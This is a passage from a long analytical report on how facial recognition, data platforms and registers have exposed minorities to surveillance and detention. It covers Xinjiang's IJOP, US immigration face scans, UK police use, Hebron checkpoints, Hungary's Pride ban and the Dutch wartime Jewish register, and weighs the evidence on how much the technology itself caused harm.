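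The 500,000 figure counts checks, so it includes everyone who walked past a camera, probably many of them several times. Readers cannot tell from it how many Uyghurs the system found or what police did about them. But surveillance is itself one of the harms in the original claim. If a camera network records the movements of one ethnic group and ignores other people in the same street, the label has already exposed that group to more surveillance.

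Police have continued to buy such systems. An expansion that began in late 2023 gave 14 police stations in Xuhui, a central district of Shanghai, Uyghur detection across thousands of cameras, according to an IPVM investigation that Turkistan Press reposted as *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection*. Very few Uyghurs live there, so face labels can greatly reduce the searching police must do to find them, even if most alerts are false.

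The consequences of an alert are much less clear. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told reporters for Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* that Uyghurs travelling in China often cannot find a hotel that will take them and typically face questioning on trains. These harms result from group membership, but a receptionist or railway officer does not need a face classifier to identify Uyghurs, because Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group.

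In January 2022, counter-terrorism police in Hangzhou invited bids for a system to monitor Uyghur university students. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes how the system was to obtain students' details from universities, calculate a terrorism risk score for each person of concern, and alert officers to "abnormal" behaviour, including unusual purchases, staying at a hotel and gathering at a religious site. The system was also to track faces, but police didn't need face labels to identify the Uyghur students because the universities' records already did so. The winning bidder priced the student monitoring part of the work at only about $23,000.

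An incident in Xinjiang itself also suggests that documents often matter more than appearance. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who was in Xinjiang in 2019, avoided trouble outside her own police precinct by passing as Han and pretending to have forgotten her identity card. One day at a shopping centre she forgot to pretend, scanned the card and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded at once, and guards pulled her aside. Something in her personal record, rather than her ethnicity, may have set it off, but the guards had apparently not been able to tell from her face that she wasn't Han.

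Police in Xinjiang also have less use for a face label because Uyghurs make up so much of the population. The magazine ChinaFile studied procurement records and concluded that authorities there target every member of certain ethnic and religious groups, while elsewhere in China they concentrate on particular suspects and outsiders. The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* (2020) cites the study's example of a Xinjiang county that planned to put 50 of its 70 new face recognition cameras in mosques, where they would mostly film Muslims whatever their software could do.

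### How the IJOP flagged people

The IJOP worked from records about named people. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) traces the system to riots in Xinjiang in July 2009. Three engineers who worked for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing warning signs, because they could not tell which Uyghurs were separatists or extremists. The government then set out to combine data from banks, railways, telephone companies and other sources. In 2015 Xinjiang's police hired a Shanghai company, Landasoft, whose software copied an IBM program for police investigations. Human Rights Watch also names China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company, as the builder of the IJOP.

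The platform took in vehicle registrations, police reports, face recognition results from cameras and answers to questionnaires that officials completed in people's homes. Sensors near the cameras logged passing smartphones, which helped officials match phones to faces. South China Morning Post's *China using big data as repression tool in restive Xinjiang region* also lists travel history, prayer habits, bank and health records, and the number of books a person owned. The software compiled a file on each person and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". It then sent officials the names of people to investigate. The officials questioned them, worked out risk scores and decided whom to detain.

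Face recognition was therefore one source of data for the IJOP, and its role was to identify which resident had passed a camera. Neither Healy nor Human Rights Watch reports a case in which the IJOP flagged someone because a classifier had judged their face to be Uyghur.

Kang found that administrators in Xinjiang used ethnicity more directly when they rated people as high, medium or low risk. They often started from 100 points and made deductions. A person could lose points for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or for being Uyghur. Kang does not report how many points people lost for each factor or how low a score had to fall before officials detained someone.

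Deducting points for being Uyghur brings every Uyghur closer to the interrogation threshold than otherwise similar Han neighbours, but it doesn't help officials choose between two Uyghurs. Suppose, in an invented version of the system, everyone starts with 100 points, loses ten for each factor, and is interrogated if they score below 80. A 30-year-old Han man with a beard loses points for his age and beard, scores 80 and goes home. A Uyghur man of the same age with the same beard scores 70 and is interrogated, because he loses another ten points for being Uyghur.

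This is the clearest sign that a group label had an effect in Xinjiang independently of behaviour associated with the group. The evidence would be stronger if detainees' scores were public, both with and without the deduction.

### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened to people the IJOP flagged come from the China Cables, secret government documents that exiled Uyghurs passed to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Four of the documents are bulletins about the system. Experts on Xinjiang and on official Chinese documents told the ICIJ they were confident the papers were genuine, and former detainees corroborated parts of them. ICIJ's *China Cables* also reports that the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism.

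Zhu Hailun, a senior Communist Party security official in Xinjiang, issued the bulletins. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the numbers from one dated 25 June 2017. In six days, the system had flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four parts of southern Xinjiang. After local checks, officials recorded these outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
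| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials detained two in three of the people the system had flagged, and the wording of the second line suggests that they meant to detain many of the others. The checks cleared at most 419 people, those with no outcome given. Over the whole campaign, an estimated one million Uyghurs, roughly one in twelve, went into the camps.

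That comparison is rough, since detention may have been more common in the south than elsewhere. It also does not establish that flags caused the difference, because the system could have flagged people whom the local police already meant to arrest. Testing this would require the detention rate in the same week for similar people without a flag, which the bulletin does not give.

Another bulletin from the same week concerns Zapya, an app that lets people send files directly from one phone to another, which is useful where internet connections are poor. Zhu reported that the system had found 1,869,100 Uyghur users of Zapya in Xinjiang in about a year. Some had links to "unauthorised imams", and 32 had joined what the government considers terrorist organisations. That is about one user in 58,000, so looking for Zapya users was a nearly useless way to find terrorists. Zhu's count of Uyghur users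 also shows that analysts could search the data by ethnicity.

A third bulletin ordered investigations of 4,341 emigrants from Xinjiang who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. Their origin and their contact with an embassy or consulate were enough to make them subjects of investigation. If officials could not rule out terrorism, police were to arrest them "the moment they cross the border".

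### The Aksu List

Unlike the bulletins, which give totals, a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees" gives individual cases. Human Rights Watch's 2020 study *中国:ビッグデータ・プログラムが新疆のムスリム系住民を標的に* ("China: Big data programme targets Muslims in Xinjiang") examines the spreadsheet, which names over 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018. For each person, it records the date of detention, the facility, the batch in which the IJOP picked the person out, and a sentence or two giving the reason.

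An anonymous source in Xinjiang had sent the file to Radio Free Asia, so Human Rights Watch spent some effort on checking it:

- Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names as those of their close relatives.
- Two of nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on a public blacklist run by China's Supreme People's Court, about the same proportion as for an earlier leaked list.
- Fourteen of 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.
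- A woman who answered one of the two foreign numbers confirmed that her sister was on the list.
- Photographs or recordings from the same source carried coordinates inside a building complex that Australian researchers had already identified as a camp.

In the one check that failed, researchers looked for court verdicts on 20 people whose crimes the file mentioned and found none, though the public database of verdicts is far from complete. No single check is decisive, but a file that passed all the others would be hard to forge. Two outside experts on Xinjiang also judged the file authentic.

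The recorded reasons for detention are mostly lawful and ordinary. Officials detained people for studying or reciting the Quran without permission, wearing a veil or a long beard, and having too many children. Other things that counted against people were using Zapya, Skype or a virtual private network, travelling to Turkey or another part of Xinjiang, and repeatedly switching off their phones. One man was listed for not paying rent on his land, and another for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Some entries give little reason beyond the person being "generally untrustworthy" or born after 1980.

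Just over 200 entries, about a tenth of the total, mention terrorism or extremism. None contains an allegation that the person committed, plotted or supported violence. About four in five of these people were listed because a relative had shared banned material or had already been detained for terrorism or extremism. The rest had supposedly downloaded or shared banned material themselves.

The woman with the sister abroad, whom the study calls Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". The IJOP had logged four calls in March 2017 between her and a foreign number, which was her sister's, and recorded their length to the second. Police questioned Ms. T about her sister around the time of her detention. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends. Because Ms. T had been training for different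 work before her detention, the sister believes the authorities forced her to take the job.

Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Uyghurs make up 80 per cent of residents in that part of Aksu, so if officials had chosen people without regard to ethnicity, about 400 of 2,000 detainees should have come from other groups. Some of the reasons for detention, such as reciting the Quran, would apply mainly to Muslims. But people of any ethnicity switch off their phones, travel to Shanghai or fall behind with the rent, and there is no sign that officials in Aksu sent a Han resident to a camp for doing so. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, also found that surveillance in Xinjiang generally ignored Han residents.

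### Whether the flags made the difference

So the flags mostly recorded behaviour, but officials applied them to one group. It is less certain how many people would have escaped detention without the platform.

Several accounts suggest that a flag could determine whether a person was detained. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, told Kang that the IJOP flagged her in 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed there had been a mistake, but then he looked her up in the system and told her that she would end up in a camp, which she did. Nureli Abliz, one of the former government engineers, said that superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie". Qabylqai's boss knew her and thought well of her, and he changed his mind because of the listing alone, so local suspicion seems unlikely to have led to her arrest without the flag.

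Kang also saw emails in which Landasoft engineers hurried to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people in the high-risk category could go free. If the bug had put them in that category, the case is close to the false-positive test described earlier, because the error alone made them look dangerous. It is the best evidence that the software itself caused detentions, though it concerns risk ratings, not ethnic labels.

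Other evidence suggests that the authorities would have detained people even without the flags. An official who had helped operate the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrests began with people whom the authorities connected to terrorism, but that every area later received a quota. "We began to arrest people randomly", the official said, and they accused drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours of being extremists. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities assigned to monitor her apartment building, and five other former officers and administrators separately told Kang about quotas. Where officials had to fill a quota, a flag may have determined who was sent to a camp but not how many people were sent.

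The official also said that people doing the checks learned to protect residents, or at least to save themselves work. When the system lost track of someone, they visited and asked whether the person had just been working in the fields. If the person said yes, they entered that answer and closed the case. At first, marking someone "suspicious" during a check led straight to detention, but later the checkers rarely used that mark. The consequences of a flag therefore changed during the campaign, and the two-in-three detention rate from June 2017 may not hold for other months.

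The earliest detentions on the Aksu List are from mid-2016, but according to the Irish Times the authorities introduced the IJOP in late 2016 and early 2017. If both dates are right, the platform cannot have prompted the first of these detentions, and somebody must have added the IJOP details to the file afterwards. Most of the campaign came later, so the dates don't show whether the platform prompted the detention of most detainees.

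The software gave officials information that neighbours and informers could not have supplied, such as the length of Ms. T's calls to the second. It also created a great deal of work, which the official described as impossible to do properly. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 police officers and built more than 7,000 police posts, so the IJOP mainly gave a huge force more people to investigate, rather than replacing human searching.

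The effect of face labels is even less certain. There is no public count of the people officials detained because a camera had labelled them Uyghur. Within Xinjiang there may be no such cases, because officials could already identify Uyghurs by their documents, names and neighbourhoods. The decision to treat Uyghurs as suspects came from the Communist Party. Outside Xinjiang, a face label could plausibly alert police to a passing Uyghur they would otherwise not have noticed, but the available records from cities there don't show what happened after an alert.

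Officials also used IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty schemes. In Turpan, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a "labor transfer" programme, which sends Uyghurs to factories in other parts of China under close supervision and often under pressure. Human Rights Watch does not report how many applicants lost a job or benefit because of a flag.

The government of Xinjiang told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime, respects people's legal rights and does not target any ethnicity. Deadly attacks had occurred in the region, including a train station bombing in 2014, and a government has good reason to investigate such violence. But a system aimed at violent people would not need to deduct points for being Uyghur, and officials in Aksu did not allege violence even by the roughly 200 people they listed for terrorism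 or extremism. The UN Human Rights Office concluded in an August 2022 report that abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, and China's government dismissed the report.

### From faces to languages

By August 2026 some of the camps appeared to have closed, according to Human Rights Watch, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remained in prison, and mass surveillance continued. No leaked material as detailed as the China Cables exists for these later years, so recent studies depend mainly on official websites and records of what government bodies try to buy.

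Language is becoming a more useful proxy for group membership. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a state laboratory that opened at Minzu University of China in Beijing in 2023. The laboratory builds language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its stated aims is to collect social media posts in those languages, including pictures and video, analyse the feelings they express and warn the authorities about them. It calls the intended product a platform for public-opinion "prevention and control".

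Ryan and colleagues found that commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the task, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. This has so far given some protection to people who write in Uyghur, because censorship software built for Chinese misses much of what they post. A good Uyghur model would remove that protection. It could single out Uyghurs without an ethnic label, since nearly everyone who writes in Uyghur is Uyghur, though it would miss the many Uyghurs who write in Chinese. The evidence so far covers research goals, funding and some testing, and the ASPI study does not connect these models to any arrest.

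In Xinjiang itself, signs of ethnic identity still appear to be among the things that can trigger surveillance, according to a study of the region's data centres by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates security threats. The study, which used government documents from 2024 and 2025, also found that people whom the system rates as high risk can face interrogation, forced labour or detention. One 2024 contract was for equipment to track students' meals, movements and evening curfew at a vocational school. The equipment included American chips too weak to fall under export controls.

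A larger C4ADS study followed in October 2026. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that it drew on 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The terms the researchers found in these records included one for identifying "non-Han persons", with its own alarm. This label is much broader than the Uyghur field in the 2017 draft, since it would cover Tibetans, Mongolians and every other minority. Such an alarm would be most useful to police in a Han district, or at the entrance to a building where they did not expect anyone from a minority.

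## Face scanning of minorities by police, soldiers and immigration agents elsewhere

Authorities in the United States, Britain, the West Bank and Hungary use face recognition software to identify people by name, not to estimate their ethnicity. The software can still expose one group more than others, because officials decide whose faces to scan. An officer may choose people by skin colour or accent, or an army may put its cameras where only one group has to pass. In such cases the officer or government applies the group label before the scan, and the software then links the person to a file.

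### Mobile Fortify in Minnesota

In December 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began sending extra immigration officers to Minnesota in a campaign called Operation Metro Surge. At its peak, more than 3,000 officers were working there, mostly in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, where the local office normally has about 80. The officers used Mobile Fortify, a phone app belonging to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

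An ICE agent points a phone at someone's face, and an app compares the picture with about 200 million images. *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* (404 Media) reports, based on user manuals, that the app can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. In a leaked email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), ICE told its officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". So an agent has to choose whom to scan before the app can provide any reason for choosing them. According to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, the person cannot refuse the scan.

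By January 2026, agents across the country had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, according to court filings described by Mother Jones (2026). There appears to be no public count of scans by ethnicity. The best evidence about whom agents chose in Minnesota comes from a lawsuit by three US citizens, who accused the government of racial profiling.

One of them, Mubashir Hussen, is a Somali American who was going out for lunch in Minneapolis when an officer got out of an unmarked car. Hussen ran, and the officer later gave this as the reason for chasing him. Officers pinned him to a wall and handcuffed him while he said that he was a citizen. He refused to let them scan his face in their car, so they drove him to an ICE office and forced him to undergo a scan there. After he showed a photograph of his passport card and gave his fingerprints, they told him to walk back, about seven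 miles in freezing weather. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) accepts most of this account, partly because video supported it. The scan came well after the arrest, so it cannot have caused it.

Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the judge reviewed 33 accounts of such encounters and found that 17 stops were based solely on race or ethnicity and 23 were made without reasonable suspicion. These accounts are not a fair sample of all stops, because the plaintiffs' lawyers collected them. But the government disputed only four and called no witnesses at the hearing.

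The judge, Eric Tostrud, concluded in March 2026 that the government had probably maintained unconstitutional policies, but he refused to order an end to them. The Spokesman-Review reports that federal agents were by then leaving Minnesota, and that he considered it speculative that they would soon stop the same plaintiffs again. His findings would not bind a later trial. The government denied having any unlawful policy. It could also cite a September 2025 Supreme Court decision that lifted limits on similar stops in Los Angeles while a case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote then that apparent ethnicity could not by itself justify a stop but could be considered with other factors.

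Ethnicity was a very poor proxy for immigration status in Minnesota. Of about 76,000 people of Somali descent in the state, roughly 4,000 are not citizens. An agent who scanned them at random would find a noncitizen about once in 19 scans, and some of those noncitizens would be in the country lawfully. Noncitizens make up a larger share of the state's 388,000 Hispanic residents, but about three-quarters of that group are citizens.

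According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, agents in Oregon testified that they had used a map-based app called Elite. They chose areas before choosing individuals, and a face recognition tool then helped with arrests in the areas the government considered promising.

### When the app is wrong, and when it is right

Abdikafi Abdullahi, a Somali American driver, was waiting for a fare at Minneapolis airport in January 2026 when about a dozen agents asked him for proof of citizenship. One said he could hear that Abdullahi's accent was different from his own. Abdullahi, a citizen since 2016, refused and started filming. By his account, their face-scanning app identified him as someone named Ali. The agents tried another scan, failed to identify him and left.

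In another case, an official testified that the app had given two different names for a detained woman, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* adds that ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. DHS has not published an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether such mistakes are common. They would be especially dangerous if agents believed the app over a person's documents.

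A correct scan can help the person scanned. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents in Chicago detained a man named Gutiérrez, who had no identification on him, photographed his face and soon conceded that he had papers. They might have held him longer without the app, but even an accurate app could not have prevented the stop.

DHS calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". This is a reasonable defence of scanning people whom officers already have grounds to suspect, but it doesn't address the complaint that agents chose people by their appearance. The app may encourage more stops by making each one quicker, though there is no public data to test this.

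DHS keeps the biometric data from the app for 15 years, including data on citizens, according to filings in a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. If agents mostly scan people from a few ethnic groups, those groups will make up most of the new records, even if no record mentions ethnicity.

ICE also plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). An earlier version for local police reportedly showed officers no personal details, only an instruction either to release the person they had scanned or to contact ICE. This would limit what local officers learn from a scan, but it would let many more officers bring people to ICE's attention.

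### Who gets scanned in South Wales

South Wales Police officers can photograph a person with a phone and compare the picture with custody photographs and other images. The UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) says this is for people an officer has reason to speak to who cannot or will not give their name. The force records whom it scans, which makes it possible to measure which people officers select.

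In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those whom South Wales Police officers chose for face scans, but about 7 per cent of residents and 11 per cent of people arrested in the area. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures and gave them to the *Guardian*. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s report.

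The total was only 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. If the 24 per cent covers all 271 people, about 65 were from ethnic minorities. The number would have been about 19 if it had matched ethnic minorities' share of the population, and about 30 if it had matched their share of arrests. Even with so few scans, chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Neither comparison shows whether officers discriminated. The resident population leaves out visitors and includes many people whom police rarely meet, such as the very old. Arrests are closer to the situations in which officers use the app, but if police already arrest minorities too readily, a comparison with arrests would miss some of the discrimination. The ideal comparison would be with everyone who failed to give a name when an officer had good reason to ask for it.

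More than half of the scans concerned people suspected of crimes, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. About one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and roughly once a fortnight officers used the app to identify someone who had died. When the software found a match, officers made an arrest in 48 per cent of cases and took no further action in a third. Separate figures for white and minority people would be useful, because if scans of minority people more often led to nothing, this would suggest that officers were scanning them on weaker grounds.

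The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach. It added that the numbers were small, the technology was new and supervisors examined each use.

A similar disparity appears in fingerprint checks, where errors in recognising dark-skinned faces cannot explain it. Many British police forces stop people and check their fingerprints with a handheld scanner. Black people were four times as likely as white people to undergo these checks, and Asian people twice as likely, according to a study reported by The Justice Gap. These ratios come from a minority of the forces that replied to the researchers, because most did not collect ethnicity data or would not release it.

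### Searching for a suspect after a crime

Retrospective face recognition begins with a picture from a crime, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Police across the UK can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches, which a trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check. The officer who runs the search does not choose a passer-by to scan, and much of the danger comes from mistakes.

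The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database, but that in some circumstances it was more likely to return innocent people from certain groups. The full study, by the National Physical Laboratory, found that at one setting the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

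The Home Office bought a replacement that it said could run without significant differences between groups. It also expressed confidence in the human checks, which it said had always been in place. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier. An ICO audit that August had given South Wales and Gwent police its highest level of assurance for retrospective searches. The audit covered compliance with data protection law, not whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups.

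The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. Its November 2026 report casts doubt on the human checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, that some users had uploaded blurred pictures, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

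Police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A possible match may be the wrong person, so the 74 per cent figure does not measure accuracy. There is also no reliable count of wrongful arrests, partly because police did not always log their use of the software. Ben Russell, the police lead on face recognition, said forces remained committed to ethical and proportionate use.

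Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, the kind of mistake the inspectors feared.

In the United States, face recognition had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed. The true number is surely higher, because defendants may never learn that software suggested their name. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers often arrested the most likely match without investigating first. A wrongful arrest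 therefore usually involves both a mistake by the software and an officer who trusts it.

### Unequal selection and unequal error

A group can suffer more wrongful matches because police scan its members more often, because the software makes more mistakes about them, or both. If e is the chance that police scan an innocent person and f is the chance that the scan produces a false match, that person's risk is:

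risk of a wrongful match = e × f

Suppose a city has two groups of 10,000 innocent people each. Police scan 400 people from the minority and 100 from the majority, and the software wrongly matches 2 per cent of the minority faces and 1 per cent of the others. Eight people from the minority and one from the majority are then falsely accused. If a better program cuts the minority's error rate to 1 per cent, the numbers become four and one. Perfect software would prevent these false accusations, but police would still stop and scan four times as many people from the minority.

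South Wales Police's live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, caused hundreds of incorrect interventions in their first few years. The force later reported none over five years, according to the local democracy reporter Ted Peskett. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that a 2023 test also found no bias at certain settings. The live cameras were apparently making very few mistakes by then, but in 2025 the force's officers were choosing minority people for phone scans at more than three times their share of the population.

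The two problems are harder to separate in retrospective searches, because the database results from earlier choices by police. Only someone with a photograph in it can become a false match. If officers have arrested one group disproportionately, that group has more faces in the database and will receive more false matches, even if the software's error rates are equal across groups. Keeping photographs of people whom police never charged adds to the imbalance. Better software reduces the number of false matches, but the rest will still fall more heavily on the group with more photographs.

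Some campaigners quote very large differences in error rates, which need careful interpretation. CaraComp cites a finding that a leading system falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This compares groups at opposite ends of the range, and a ratio can be very large even when both rates are low. The difference is still a good reason to test software on the people police will use it on.

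### Hebron

Israel's army controls a part of Hebron where some 33,000 Palestinians live alongside several hundred Israeli settlers. *Automated Apartheid* (Amnesty International, 2023) describes a face recognition system called Red Wolf at some checkpoints there. Soldiers do not need to choose whom to scan, because the camera's location determines who passes it. The report draws on visits, interviews with residents and testimony from soldiers collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans.

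A camera scans each Palestinian who enters the checkpoint and compares the face with a database that, according to Amnesty, contains only Palestinians. If the system recognises the person, it shows the soldiers whether to let them through. If it does not, a soldier can add the face to the database, which improves later recognition. The system can lead soldiers to turn back people on their way home. Settlers use other roads and do not go through the same process.

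The army's rules on movement already distinguish Palestinians from other people, so the software does not have to. Soldiers were stopping Palestinians and checking their identity cards at these checkpoints long before Red Wolf was introduced. It is therefore difficult to measure how much the system adds to the restrictions, although it makes checks easier to repeat and gives the army a record of people's movements. Some residents told Amnesty that surveillance discouraged protest and visits from friends, but Amnesty did not estimate how many people had changed their behaviour.

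The Israeli military replied that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' daily lives, and that it could not discuss its capabilities. Palestinians have attacked soldiers and settlers in Hebron, so the army has a security concern. That would justify checking people who pass a sensitive point, but it would not explain why Palestinians but not settlers have to be in the database.

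The military later also used face recognition in Gaza. Sheera Frenkel reported in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that soldiers had detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in November 2023, after cameras identified him and a program found his name on a list of wanted people. They released him two days later, and he said soldiers had beaten him. On this account the software recognised his face correctly and the mistake was in the list, so a lower rate of false matches would not have helped him. Intelligence officers also told Frenkel that the system had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

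### Hungary's Pride law

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, the capital's annual march for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the new law let police use face recognition to identify them.

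In Hungary, police send a still picture to a state forensic institute, which compares it with photographs from official documents. A match identifies someone who attended the march, but attendance is weak evidence that the person is gay when many heterosexual people march in support. Even so, a fine would create an official record linking a named person to the march, and a hostile employer or relative might take that record as evidence of the person's sexual orientation.

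Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the march a city event, and it went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban. Organisers estimated that up to 200,000 people came, several times the previous record. In July the police announced that they would not take action against those who had attended, because the dispute over the ban could have left people unsure whether the march was legal. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026, though they would hardly have needed facial recognition to identify the mayor.

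The Hungarian case is therefore good evidence that the authorities intended to use face recognition against people at a minority's event, but not that this led to mass fines. Here, too, more accurate software would have increased the danger, because police could have fined more of the people they photographed.

### Staying away

The threat of identification may have deterred some people from attending in Budapest despite the large crowd, because a high total can hide a change in who attends. For example, a gay teacher in a small town may have stayed at home while several heterosexual supporters came because of the ban.

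*Insecure Communities* (Theodore, 2013) reported a telephone survey of 2,004 Latino adults in four large American counties. At the time, police were sending the fingerprints of people they arrested to the immigration authorities under a programme called Secure Communities. Forty-four per cent of respondents said they would be less likely to report a crime against them because they feared that police would ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew. The figure was 70 per cent among undocumented immigrants and 28 per cent among Latinos born in the United States, who could not themselves be deported. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and some would probably call the police in a real emergency.

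*Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2022) used the staggered rollout of Secure Communities to compare changes in benefit take-up over the same period between counties that had the programme and counties that did not yet have it. After it began, fewer Hispanic citizens took up food assistance and subsidised health insurance, even though they could not be deported. The decline was concentrated in households that included noncitizens, as one would expect if people were protecting relatives. The staggered rollout makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but the programme involved both data collection and the threat of deportation, and the study cannot separate their effects.

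Evidence about worship is more anecdotal. *Mapping Muslims* (2013), by civil rights organisations in New York, drew on 57 interviews with American Muslims about a police programme that had sent informers into mosques and catalogued Muslim neighbourhoods. People described going to the mosque less, avoiding political conversation and changing how they dressed. The interviews help explain why someone might make these changes, but there were only 57 and campaigners chose whom to interview, so they cannot show how common the changes were.

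*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch findings that some Minnesota residents stayed indoors for weeks during Operation Metro Surge. The campaign disrupted work, school and medical care, and Minneapolis estimated that it cost the community and city government $700 million. The city was in a legal dispute with the federal government, so it had an interest in a high figure. Even if the estimate is right, little of the cost can be attributed to face scanning. Agents were making thousands of arrests, and two people had died in shootings, so residents had ample reason to stay at home whether or not they knew about Mobile Fortify.

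## Registers, identity cards and lists used in organised violence

During the Second World War, Nazi Germany and its collaborators killed about 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The Netherlands also had the most complete population register of the three countries, and many historians have linked this to its higher death rate. Researchers can test the link unusually well because they have both the occupiers' registration lists and the names of the dead for hundreds of Dutch towns.

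### What the Dutch register recorded

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and in 1938 they began keeping a separate card for every resident. People had to report each change of address or marital status. The German occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from these cards. According to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* ("The importance of registering Jews for their destruction"), they gave up the idea because the cards showed only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, while Nazi rules defined Jews mainly by their grandparents. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who supervised the registers, warned that tracing everybody's ancestry in older records would take years.

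In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,800 people did so, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as fully Jewish, which usually meant having three or four Jewish grandparents. Clerks compared the forms with the population register, wrote a "J" on the matching cards and attached a clip to make them quick to find.

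Almost everyone obeyed the order to register. According to *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017), most Jews assumed that the people around them already knew they were Jewish, and municipal registers and the ten-yearly census had long recorded religion. In early 1941 they could hardly have foreseen how the lists would be used.

The new registration reached some people whom the old cards would have missed. On a recovered list of 77,238 Amsterdam Jews, about 8 per cent, or roughly 6,300 people, belonged to no Jewish congregation, though many of them had relatives or colleagues who knew about their ancestry.

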